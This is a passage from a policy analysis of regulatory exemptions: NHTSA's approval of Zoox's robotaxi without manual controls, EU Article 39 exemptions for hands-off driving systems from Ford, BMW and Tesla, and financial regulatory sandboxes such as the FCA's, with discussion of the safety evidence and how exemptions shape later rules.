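Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after it received the demonstration exemption. NHTSA opened a 30-day comment period in March 2026, received about 120 comments, and announced its approval on 30 July. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles each year. NHTSA (2026) exempted the car from parts of eight standards. By then it had already proposed or announced changes to most of those standards.

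| Standard | Subject | Status of the general standard in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windshield defrosting | Change proposed |
| 104 | Windshield wiping and washing | Change proposed |
| 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Change announced |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Change announced |
| 135 | Brakes | Change proposed |
| 201 | Protection in interior impacts | Change announced, for sun visors and warning labels |
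| 205 | Window glass | Not on the agency's list |
| 208 | Protection in crashes | Change announced, for sun visors and warning labels |

Zoox relied only on overall equivalence, although its car is electric and it might have tried the easier low-emission test, as Nuro did. NHTSA judged equivalence by how the car's equipment performed. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives the example of whether the car stops at least as quickly as one with a brake pedal. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle" (Carrier Management, 2026).

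Outsiders could check only part of Zoox's evidence because the company asked NHTSA to keep some of it confidential, and NHTSA published redacted versions. TTD, a federation of transport unions, wanted NHTSA to reject the petition because it lacked transparent and verifiable information, including on the risk of someone interfering with the controls. MEMA, the vehicle suppliers' association, supported the petition. It argued that the law does not require strict compliance from a design that achieves the same safety by other means, and that controlled exemptions let companies test new safety systems in real traffic (MEMA, 2026).

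The conditions resemble those of the demonstration exemption, except that Zoox may charge fares. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists remote assistants on duty at all times, no driving in bad weather, limits on carrying young children, monthly reports, and prompt incident reports with video. Zoox must also tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases and be able to halt the whole fleet if the agency orders it. Carrier Management adds that Zoox may not sell the cars to the public, must publish maps of where they operate, and must keep its remote operators in the United States. Paid rides also require state and local approval, which Zoox was still seeking in Nevada and California, according to Smart Cities Dive.

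NHTSA has changed how it sets such terms. In the past it seldom attached conditions to a Part 555 exemption, and when it did, it fixed them for the life of the vehicle. Zoox's exemption imposes a general duty to accept oversight, and the details are in a separate "operational authorization" that the agency can revise. If the software improves, Zoox can ask to drive in new places or under looser terms without applying for a new exemption. NHTSA says the approach "builds on processes that have proven effective" in the demonstration programme, which is direct evidence that one set of approvals shaped the next.

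This makes sense for software that changes every few months, but it weakens the public's role. In March NHTSA asked what kinds of terms it should set but did not propose any. Under its guidance, it discusses conditions with the applicant before granting an exemption and publishes each authorization after issuing it. The statute guarantees a public comment period on the application, but the places and conditions in which the cars drive can change later without another comment period.

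Other companies may follow Zoox's conditions before any rule requires them to, which would make those conditions a de facto standard. The agency's guidance makes the new approach available for any Part 555 application. The law firm Baker Donelson advises manufacturers to start building the monitoring and reporting systems those conditions require, since future exemptions or national rules will probably require them too. One firm's advice doesn't show how many companies will follow it.

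### No standard for the driving itself

In its decision, quoted by Axios, NHTSA noted that there are no performance requirements for an automated system that replaces a human driver. It added that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding whether to grant an exemption.

The reasoning appears to follow from the statute, which requires NHTSA to compare the exempted vehicle with one that meets the standards. No standard covers automated driving, so a company could put the same software, good or bad, into a car with a steering wheel and pedals, and that car would comply. Zoox's robotaxi differs from that car only in its equipment, so the equivalence test covers only equipment. NHTSA has the yardstick that Barron and Rakoff describe when it assesses brakes, but not when it assesses driving.

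On a broader reading of the statute, "overall safety level" might naturally include how well an automated car drives. NHTSA must also find that an exemption serves the public interest, and it says it can set terms to ensure this. A term that bans driving in heavy rain is, in effect, a rule about driving. The agency can therefore restrict where and when the system operates, even if it cannot require a higher standard of driving as a condition of approval.

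That leaves a large part of safety without a federal standard. No provision specifies how reliably the system must notice a pedestrian, stop for a school bus or make way for a fire engine. Driverless vehicles have already failed at some of these tasks. In July 2026 Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles obstructing police and other emergency workers. Other robotaxis had driven around stopped school buses and into construction zones.

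The reporting conditions fill some of this gap. They should reveal problems well before anyone is killed, and NHTSA can suspend or revoke Zoox's permission. It can also use its ordinary powers over defects, which cover software even where no standard does. After Morrison's letter, Zoox recalled all 105 of its cars to update their software because the cars might not detect heavy smoke at an emergency scene. Zoox had to count its system failures and hard stops, but as far as the August 2025 letter shows, the conditions set no limit on either, and NHTSA kept full discretion to decide how many were too many.

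The exemption's conditions also apply only to Zoox. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, modifies conventional cars and needs no such exemption. It must report crashes under a general order that covers all automated vehicles, but it has no exemption for NHTSA to withdraw. The federal government supervises Zoox's driving more closely because the car has no steering wheel, even though a steering wheel doesn't make a Waymo drive more safely when no one is using it.

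Tesla may benefit most from NHTSA's narrow reading. It has begun to build the Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, and has not applied for an exemption. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, told Axios that the decision "removes any question" of the driving system's performance and so helps Tesla move towards self-certification. Zoox's three-year dispute suggests that self-certifying would be risky while the old equipment standards remain in force, but Tesla expects those standards to change.

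### What a fleet of this size can prove

Cathy Chase, head of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that there was "no evidence yet" that automated vehicles are safe. That is too broad a claim for the whole industry, since a study by an insurers' research institute, listed by Carrier Management, found fewer crashes among Waymo's cars than among human drivers. Zoox uses a different system, and it is unclear how much evidence its own fleet can supply.

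Nearly 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so the rate was roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. The table shows how many deaths to expect in a year from a robotaxi fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver, and the chance of a year with none. The calculations assume that a busy robotaxi covers 50,000 miles a year, or about 137 miles a day.

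| Vehicles | Miles in a year | Expected deaths | Chance of a year without deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 5.25 million | 0.06 | 94% |
| 2,500 | 125 million | 1.5 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 250 million | 3 | 5% |

Zoox's original fleet of 105 cars is too small to prove much about deaths. Even if the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, the fleet would more likely than not go a year without a fatal crash. With 2,500 cars, a year without a fatal crash would be encouraging, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have more than a one-in-five chance of it. It would take a full year without a death from all 5,000 cars to meet the usual 95 percent standard of proof, and that would show only that the cars are no worse than average.

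A fleet safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. If Zoox's cars were twice as safe as human drivers, 5,000 of them would cause 1.5 deaths a year on average, with a 22 percent chance of causing none in a given year. One death would not show whether the cars were safer. The average death rate for human drivers is also an easy benchmark to beat, because it includes drunk drivers, bad weather and fast rural roads that Zoox avoids. A fairer comparison would use a lower rate, which would take more miles to test.

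Deaths are therefore the wrong measure for a fleet under the cap, except as a warning if there are many. Injuries and minor crashes are far more frequent, so the reports to NHTSA could support a comparison of these much sooner. But a system that avoids small collisions might still make rare, severe mistakes. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports that half a million people had ridden in Zoox's vehicles by July 2026, which shows demand but is little evidence of safety.

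### From exemptions to new standards

NHTSA issued its first general rule for cars without manual controls in March 2022, four years before the Zoox exemption. The rule amended occupant-protection standards that had referred throughout to a driver's seat and a steering wheel. It allowed a car without them to comply by protecting the person in the left front seat like any other front passenger, and it stopped requiring delivery vehicles that carry no people to meet standards meant to protect occupants.

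The agency had proposed this rule in March 2020, a month after it approved Nuro's vehicle. Nuro's exemption concerned standard 500 and the rule amended other standards, so the exemption did not supply the rule's content. General Motors' 2018 petition is a more likely influence because it covered several of the same occupant standards as the rule, although it never led to an exemption. An agency can learn from an application where its rules are out of date, even if it never grants the exemption.

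The present rewrite overlaps much more closely with an exemption. NHTSA has proposed or announced changes to seven of the eight standards from which it exempted Zoox, as the earlier table shows. But the order of events suggests that the exemption and the changes have a common cause. *The On-Ramp* (Venable, 2026) traces the changes partly to a research report that NHTSA published in July 2025, a month before Zoox applied for its commercial exemption. The agency sent its brake proposal to the White House in May 2026 and published it in June (Popa, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, 2026), before it approved Zoox's exemption. Any car designed to run without a driver would run into the same rules on pedals, mirrors and wipers. The planned changes also cover standards from which Zoox did not seek an exemption, including those on gear shifting and electronic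 stability control.

The Zoox exemption is more closely linked to a change in the exemption process itself. Part 555 had covered only vehicles built after an exemption took effect, which would have kept Zoox's existing cars out of paid service. On 31 July 2026, the day the Zoox exemption took effect, NHTSA published an interim final rule that removed this limit. Such a rule can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. NHTSA later gave the public 30 more days to comment, at the request of the main carmakers' association. The problem was not unique to Zoox, since NHTSA had discussed it in an earlier letter about test vehicles. But the timing strongly suggests that Zoox's 105 cars played a part in the change.

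NHTSA also intends to use the exemption to gather evidence for a national standard. Baker Donelson reports that the agency gave this as the express purpose of Zoox's reporting conditions. The data could just as well lead NHTSA to reject Zoox's conditions as to adopt them, and other factors will also influence the standard. In July 2026, before the approval, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) presented planned requirements for automated vehicles' behavior as a response to their mishaps on the road.

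Companies are investing in far more production than the law now allows. According to Funk, Amazon hopes to build up to 10,000 robotaxis a year at its plant near Silicon Valley, four times the annual cap. That gives Amazon a strong interest in a higher cap or new standards before July 2028.

Congress has not raised the cap. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* describes a draft bill that would lift it to 90,000 vehicles a year. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year and deaths occurred at the average rate for human drivers, these vehicles would be involved in about 54 deaths a year. A fleet that size would quickly show whether the vehicles are safer than human drivers, but if they were not, many more people could die than under the current cap. Congress Docket records that a House committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 votes to 1, but Holland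 & Knight (2026) found no major provisions on automated vehicles in it.

The leading bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, passed a subcommittee 12 to 11. It would require a federal safety standard very different from any before it, according to Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that the draft would let companies deploy vehicles commercially without public notice or even a minimal federal safety evaluation. By August, Baker Donelson judged that efforts in Congress had stalled. A separate House draft on commercial vehicles would require manufacturers to show that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver, a comparison missing from the Zoox decision.

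NHTSA has started work on its own "competency standards" for automated driving. The law requires safety standards to be objective, and it is easier to write an objective standard for stopping distance than for judgment in traffic. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of the engineering society SAE will gather data for the competency standards. Morrison expects the first ones by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, some months before the consortium ends.

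The equipment standards will probably change sooner. Once they do, NHTSA says, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary." Cars that Zoox has already built under its exemption would remain subject to its conditions for life. A company could self-certify a new robotaxi that met the revised standards and operate it without a remote assistant, a monthly report or a fleet-wide off switch, unless the competency standards or some other rule required them by then.

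## Hands-off driving assistance in the European Union

EU law connects exemptions to general rules more directly than American law does. Under Regulation 2018/858, which governs vehicle approval, the European Commission must start changing a rule once it has authorised an exemption from that rule. In March 2024 the member states backed exemptions for Ford and BMW systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Tesla wants an exemption for a system that also works in towns. The member states may vote on Tesla's request on 15 December 2026, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

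All three are "Level 2" systems. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and remains responsible, unlike a passenger in Zoox's robotaxi.

### Articles 39 and 40

Article 39, headed *Exemptions for new technologies or new concepts*, is the part of the EU's type-approval law that applies when a technology is incompatible with an existing requirement. Together with Article 40, it sets out this procedure:

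1. A manufacturer applies to one national approval authority. It must explain why its technology conflicts with the rules, and present test results proving at least the level of safety that the waived requirements provide.
2. Until the Commission decides, that authority may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. It must send its file to the Commission and the other member states.
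3. Other countries may accept the provisional approval on their own territory by writing to the first authority.
4. The member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population.
5. If the Commission then authorises the exemption, the approval is valid for at least 36 months. The Commission can restrict it, for example by capping the number of vehicles.
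6. The Commission must "immediately take the necessary steps" to adapt the rules. If the exemption departs from a UN regulation, it must propose an amendment at the UN. The restrictions end once the amended rules are in place.

If the Commission refuses, the first authority must revoke the provisional approval six months later. Cars built under the approval before then can still go on sale in the countries that accepted it. This protects a carmaker with unsold stock, but it isn't obvious how the rule would apply to software that the company can switch off remotely. If the Commission agrees but the rules have not changed in time, the first country can ask the Commission to extend the approval.

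The procedure makes an early approval more likely to shape the eventual rule. The approval can spread to many countries before the EU-wide vote, and afterwards the Commission has to work towards a rule that fits the new technology. Article 39 does not provide for public comment at any stage, whereas NHTSA must invite it before granting a Part 555 exemption. But the Commission can only propose changes to a UN regulation, and countries outside the EU, such as Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom, help decide whether to adopt them.

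### Ford and BMW

Ford launched its BlueCruise system in Great Britain, Germany and Spain in 2023, as Future Transport News reported. It works only on designated stretches of motorway. AutoTechInsight's *Ford gets regulatory nod to use BlueCruise technology in Germany* reports that an important requirement for the German authorities was an infrared camera behind the steering wheel that checks whether the driver is watching the traffic.

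The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, tried to stop the EU-wide authorisation. It wrote to the Commission on 18 March 2024, the day before the committee's vote (ETSC, 2024). Three days earlier, a UN task force on driver assistance had failed to agree on whether to regulate hands-free driving. ETSC argued that an exemption was premature while those talks continued. The committee approved both systems in a closed meeting, according to ETSC's *EU approves ‘hands off’ level 2 driving systems despite safety fears* (2024). Ford's *BlueCruise Hands-Free Driving Tech Approved for European Highways* (2024) reports that by the end of July, drivers could use BlueCruise on more than 133,000 kilometres of road in 15 European countries.

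ETSC also objected to the benchmark used to justify the exemptions. A main argument for them was that a hands-free system with a driver-monitoring camera would be no less safe than a hands-on system approved under UN Regulation 79, the older rule on steering. That rule lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for 15 seconds and does not require the car to check where they are looking. ETSC wanted to know how hands-free systems compared with hands-on systems that had the same kind of camera.

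That would have been a better test of whether letting go of the wheel is dangerous. But the law favoured the carmakers, because Article 39 requires only the level of safety that the waived requirement provides. That requirement, the yardstick in Barron and Rakoff's sense, hardly dealt with drivers' attention.

### Regulation 171 before and after the exemptions

The UN was already replacing that benchmark with Regulation 171, which covers "driver control assistance systems" that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. The original proposal, summarised in *DCAS* (2024) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, required a car to check both the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver stopped responding, the car had to issue stronger warnings and eventually stop.

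The UN has since loosened the regulation in stages, each called a "series of amendments". The 01 series allowed a car to start a manoeuvre such as a lane change by itself and to skip "hands-on requests", the warnings to hold the wheel. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these provisions come from a 2024 document of the UN working party on automated vehicles. EUR-Lex lists Regulation 171 among the rules up for amendment at the UN vehicle forum's session of 4 to 7 March 2025, a year after the committee's vote on Ford and BMW.

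The working party adopted a draft of the 02 series in January 2026, and the UN adopted the final version in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) reports that the 02 series lets a car start manoeuvres on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The car may also start them on other roads, but there the driver must keep hold of the wheel.

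It is unclear whether the exemptions changed the rule, though the sequence suggests they might have. The task force could not agree on hands-free driving in March 2024, the EU allowed it four days later, and an amendment was ready within a year. Article 40 also obliged the Commission to propose one. But the task force had put hands-free driving on its agenda before the committee voted, as the second phase of a planned programme. The most specific condition shared by the exemptions and the amendment, a camera that watches the driver, is weak evidence of the exemptions' influence, because the original Regulation 171 already required cars to check the driver's eyes.

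The exemptions may still have affected the negotiations. Once Ford and BMW could sell hands-off systems across the EU, European delegates had less reason to resist a rule allowing such systems. This is an inference from the dates and the law, and the rule-makers have not confirmed it.

Better evidence exists on whether the UN learned from the exempted cars, and it suggests the UN learned little. At the January 2026 session, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them again, and Norway's asked something similar. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) reproduces the official record of the exchange. The task force's chair replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations. Nobody in the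 recorded exchange cited the experience of Ford's or BMW's customers, who had been driving hands-free across the EU for well over a year.

One reason may be that the EU collected little of that experience. ETSC noted in 2024 that the EU, unlike the United States, did not require companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems and had no agency with the powers of the American crash investigators.

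### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

*Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. Tesla has since given the system a less ambitious name in Europe, Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW says it tested the system for more than a year and a half on its track and on public roads. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. The car warns drivers who look away and temporarily blocks the system if they are repeatedly inattentive.

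Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's published case for the exemption, lists five departures it requested from the 01 series of Regulation 171:

- On motorways, the car may start manoeuvres itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as it can monitor the driver visually.
- It may do the same on all other roads.
- It may start a manoeuvre even if it has detected that the driver is inattentive or is showing a warning.
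- It may exceed the limit on lateral acceleration, the sideways force in a bend.
- In certain cases it may exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic.

RDW attributes the conflict with the rules to the way the software works. In *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation for RDW, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) contrast traditional systems, which sense, plan and act in separate steps, with "end-to-end" systems. In an end-to-end system, one large machine learning model turns sensor data into driving commands. They write that such a system may not meet every requirement because it sometimes cannot practically be held to specific limits and because traditional testing has trouble with repeatability. Tesla likewise argues that its software is probabilistic and does not fit rules written for deterministic systems.

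This explanation fits some of the exemptions better than others. It may be hard to guarantee that a learned system never exceeds a given sideways force, and repeated tests of the same manoeuvre may give slightly different results. But a car can display a hands-on request to the driver whatever kind of software does the steering.

Tesla's later concessions support this distinction. To satisfy other governments, it agreed in the autumn of 2026 to require hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. It also reduced how far a driver can let the car exceed the speed limit, from 50 percent to 10 percent. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, that lowers the maximum from 75 km/h to 55. Both are fixed numerical limits on an end-to-end system. Tesla also complains in its document that the rules "limit usability and comfort", so some of the exemptions seem to reflect the product it wants to sell as much as the technology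 inside it.

### How far the new UN rules fit Tesla

The 2026 amendments cover some of what Tesla needed. The table compares them with Tesla's five requests and RDW's separate point about testing.

| What Tesla's system needed | UN amendments of 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off manoeuvres on motorways | Allowed in the 02 series | Close |
| Hands-off manoeuvres on other roads | Manoeuvres allowed, but with hands on the wheel | Partial |
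| Manoeuvres despite an inattentive driver | Clarified requirements for inattentive drivers | No sign of the same freedom |
| More sideways force in bends | No matching change listed | None apparent |
| Driving above the speed limit | No matching change listed | None apparent |
| Tests that suit learned software | Clarified repeatability for "non-rule-based" algorithms | Close |

The proposal on repeatability looks the most suspicious, because it addresses a problem that RDW had identified in systems like Tesla's. It was part of a planned supplement to the 01 series, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) dates it 14 April 2026, four days after the Dutch approval. But it appears to draw on drafts that the working party had discussed in January, so the approval cannot have produced it. RDW had been testing Tesla's system long before January, and what it learned could have reached the drafters. Still, any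 company with end-to-end software would run into the same problem, so it is at least as likely that this type of software led to both RDW's finding and the proposal.

The same supplement would let cars drive at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. The definition in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) includes at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The working party adopted the supplement in May and sent it to a vote in November 2026.

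Tesla accepted its own 130 km/h threshold several months after this draft appeared. The draft may have shaped the exemption here, although 130 km/h is also a common motorway limit in Europe.

Hands-off driving in towns remains the largest gap. ETSC considers the 02 series already too permissive, and Norway's representative warned that it might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. Tesla's system goes further than either text allows.

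### Tesla's comparison groups

Most of Tesla's statistical evidence compares the 2025 North American crashes of Teslas using its system with those of two groups of Teslas driven by people. The table shows the miles each group drove and how much lower the rate of major collisions was with Tesla's system.

| Group | Miles in 2025 | Share on motorways | Major collisions with Tesla's system, by comparison |
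|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's system, on its newer hardware | 1.9 billion | 63% | – |
| Manual driving, with active safety features | 25 billion | 46% | 40–69% lower |
| Manual driving, without those features | 161 million | 44% | 71–90% lower |

The larger reductions are less informative. The cars without active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, are mostly early Model S and Model X vehicles. Tesla defends the comparison on the grounds that the average car on European roads is about 12 years old and often lacks such features too. But new and old cars differ in many ways besides their driving software, and their drivers may also differ.

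Manual driving with active safety features is a fairer comparison. Tesla also compares each type of road separately, which matters because its system does more of its driving on motorways. However, the company acknowledges that its fleet data do not account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers decide when to switch the system on, and they may well leave it off in the snow or at a confusing junction. Tesla says the results are associations, not causal estimates.

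Neither group answers the question in Article 39, which requires at least the safety that the waived requirements provide. The natural comparison is therefore with a car whose assistance system complies with Regulation 171. That system would prompt the driver to hold the wheel and would not start a lane change while the driver was looking away. Tesla mainly compares its system with manual driving. The system could be safer than that and still be more dangerous than a version that met the rule.

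Another problem is that some of the evidence comes from the United States, and RDW stresses that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. It has good reason to, since NHTSA is investigating the American version for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when glare or other conditions impair the cameras. But if the difference makes those investigations less relevant, it also makes the 1.9 billion American miles less relevant, so neither side can fairly use only the American evidence that suits it.

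Tesla has much less evidence from Europe. Its engineering fleet drove over 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to UPS's drone flights, this shows only that such collisions probably happen less than once every 264,000 miles, or 26 years of driving at 10,000 miles a year. Tesla's engineering drivers also presumably paid closer attention than most owners would.

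In Tesla's tests in six European cities, the system passed over 99 percent of more than 230,000 encounters with things like traffic lights and crossings, and none was "safety-critical". It passed 98.9 percent of 6,974 roundabout tests, all but about 77.

The evidence for two of the exemptions is weaker than the percentages make it seem. To justify letting the car start manoeuvres when the driver may be inattentive, Tesla reports that only 2.5 percent of lane changes came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver monitoring system, but that is almost 13 million of the 513 million lane changes. To justify speeding, Tesla examined 708 cases in Europe and found that the car almost never went faster than the fastest vehicle around it. This shows that the car kept up with traffic, but not that doing so was as safe as obeying the limit.

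*Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that experts who examined the methodology for Reuters concluded that Tesla's study offered no evidence for its claim that the system saves lives. The figures are compatible with a real benefit, but they can't establish its size or show that it would remain in a fair comparison.

RDW had more than these statistics to rely on. Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, checks of its simulation tools, track tests, and a "driving behaviour exam" on public roads. This process is more demanding than reading a company's report. ETSC asked RDW to publish the evidence behind its conclusion that the system benefits road safety, since outsiders cannot check that conclusion without it.

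### Drivers who stop paying attention

ETSC's main concern about all these systems is that drivers become less attentive as the car becomes more capable. In its 2024 letter, it cited a survey of regular users of two hands-free systems in the United States, in which 53 percent of one system's users and 42 percent of the other's were comfortable treating their system as self-driving. The insurers' institute behind the survey had also just rated the safeguards of 14 assistance systems and found 11 poor, including those of systems from Ford and BMW.

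An industry-sponsored study found hands-off driving no riskier than hands-on driving. But a safety co-driver sat in the car during the road tests, and few people would pick up their phone with an observer next to them. ETSC therefore had reason to ask for independent research, although its own evidence was mostly about drivers' attitudes and behaviour and did not show how many more crashes to expect.

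RDW responds that Tesla's system monitors the driver continuously and strictly, which makes it safer than other assistance systems. It also says that using the system "correctly" contributes to road safety. ETSC worries about people who use it incorrectly. It points out that a camera can detect whether drivers are looking at the road, but not whether they are thinking about it.

Tesla reports that drivers using its system on motorways had a third as many fatigue events as people driving manually. If the car's own monitor counts these events, the figure leaves out any inattention that the monitor misses.

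In March 2026, American crash investigators concluded that overreliance on driving assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes. ETSC then asked RDW how it had assessed the risk that drivers would become overconfident after weeks or months. Tests with professional drivers can hardly measure this risk, so much depends on monitoring after approval. RDW's procedure includes monitoring and reporting requirements specific to the exemptions, and France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. The results could provide the evidence that was missing from the UN's discussions in January, if the authorities share them.

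### From one approval to an EU-wide vote

Tesla's approval spread quickly, at first mostly among smaller countries. Lithuania accepted it in May. In September, Slovenia became the sixth country to allow the system, after Estonia, Denmark and Belgium. The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD* notes that Slovenia did not test the system itself, because the procedure allows a country to rely on the Dutch assessment. By early December about a dozen countries had approved it, including Italy, the most populous of them.

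Each acceptance adds little new evidence about safety, but it makes a refusal more disruptive. The Next Web suggests that governments find it harder to oppose a system that is already legal in a neighboring country. A refusal would now end approvals in about a dozen countries after six months, and owners there could lose a feature they had started to use. Article 39 allows this mild form of lock-in by letting approvals spread before the vote.

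The larger countries nevertheless used their votes to get stricter terms. France at first said it would oppose the system in its original form, mainly because of speeding and driver monitoring, and Sweden was also concerned about speed. Germany's transport minister met Tesla in September, and they agreed on the 10 percent speed margin. Germany then publicly supported quick approval.

The committee met twice without voting, and the Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. According to Jakobi, the Commission wrote in a letter that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary. On 4 December, France announced that it would vote in favour. France's support matters because of the population threshold,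 but it does not guarantee approval.

ETSC objects to how these decisions are made as well as to their content. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it complained of "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors", although the committee's voters represent national governments, which made Tesla tighten its terms. ETSC made a stronger argument the same day in a letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). Because Article 40 requires the Commission to adapt the rules after an authorisation, a vote on one company's product is in effect a decision on future policy. ETSC wanted public discussions to produce a consensus before any vote.

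In their presentation, RDW's representatives Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that Article 40 will afterwards start a public discussion with all stakeholders about new or amended rules. That discussion could be useful, because ETSC has been able to present its objections at the UN task force but has no formal role in the EU committee. However, by then the Commission would already be required to propose rules that accommodate the technology. ETSC's demand for consensus, though, would let any determined opponent delay a decision indefinitely.

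The UN task force is taking a break until it receives "concrete proposals", and the United Kingdom and Japan had earlier wanted to pause its work on driver assistance. If the EU authorises Tesla's system, Article 40 will require the Commission to supply such a proposal, and the terms negotiated with Tesla would be a convenient starting point. The 10 percent speed margin came out of talks between one company and one ministry, although it is a round number that anyone might have picked. If it appeared in the next amendment to Regulation 171, that would be stronger evidence of ratification than anything in the history of the Ford and BMW exemptions.

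## Financial sandboxes and no-action letters

Financial regulators have turned individual permission into standing programmes that companies can apply to join. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, and more than fifty countries have since introduced their own. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter in 2017 to Upstart, whose AI model helps decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Upstart gave up the letter in 2022 because it wanted to change its model faster than the CFPB could review the changes. Independent reviews of the model influenced how some other companies test theirs, but in 2026 the CFPB removed the rule that the most important of those tests was based on.

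### How the British sandbox works

A company normally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to offer regulated financial services in the UK. The FCA's sandbox lets it first try a product on a limited number of real customers.

To enter the FCA's sandbox, a product must be in scope, genuinely innovative, good for consumers and ready to test, and the company must need the sandbox's support. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, a company has a stronger case for needing support if its product doesn't easily fit the existing rules, or if full authorisation would cost too much for a short trial. Its case is weaker if it has a large compliance department or a dedicated FCA supervisor who could answer its questions. The first group of 24 companies, chosen from 69 applicants, nevertheless included the banks HSBC and Lloyds, according to Ellis, in *FCA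 reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*.

The FCA can then offer four main kinds of help:

- **Restricted authorisation** allows a new company to carry out only the activities it needs for the test.
- **Individual guidance** explains how the FCA interprets a rule for that particular product.
- **A rule waiver** lifts or modifies one of the FCA's own rules for the test. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page notes that the authority cannot waive national or international law.
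- **A "no enforcement action" letter** covers cases where guidance and waivers won't do. It lasts only as long as the test and does not limit what the company owes its customers.

Each applicant submits a testing plan, which should cover how to end the trial without harming customers. After the trial, a company with restricted authorisation can drop the product, or ask the FCA to lift the restrictions and continue under the ordinary rules. The sandbox is less likely than a vehicle exemption to produce a substitute standard, because most of its tools help companies meet the existing rules.

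Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* describes a survey by Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance in which most sandbox participants considered the authorisation process daunting.

### What fundraising can show

In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, the main quantitative study of the sandbox, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) measured whether it helps companies raise money. Companies entered at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had entered with those that had not yet. This is better than comparing admitted companies with rejected ones, because the FCA presumably picks promising applicants, which would have attracted more investment anyway.

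After entering the FCA's sandbox, companies raised 15 percent more capital and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. Some of the increase in capital could reflect the timing of entry, because the FCA admits companies when they are ready to test, and a company with a finished product may be about to look for investors anyway.

Even if the whole effect is real, it is not evidence that the products are safe for consumers. Investors want to know whether a company will be allowed to operate and whether it will make money. Admission to the sandbox can reassure them about both, although the FCA tells applicants that it will not endorse their proposals or introduce them to investors. A loan with a hidden fee might harm borrowers and still be an excellent investment until the regulator notices the fee. To measure safety, a study would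 have to compare complaints, losses and unfair refusals between customers of sandbox companies and customers of similar companies outside the sandbox. It would also have to follow the customers after the trial, because a small test can easily miss a rare harm.

### Favoured companies and lenient regulators

The funding result also supports a criticism of sandboxes. Knight and Mitchell (2020) argue in *The Sandbox Paradox* that the benefits that attract firms to a sandbox are privileges that outside competitors lack. A participant may get relief from a rule, easier access to officials and a signal of quality to show investors. If entry brings in 15 percent more capital, a rival that the regulator turns away misses out on that funding, perhaps for reasons unrelated to its product.

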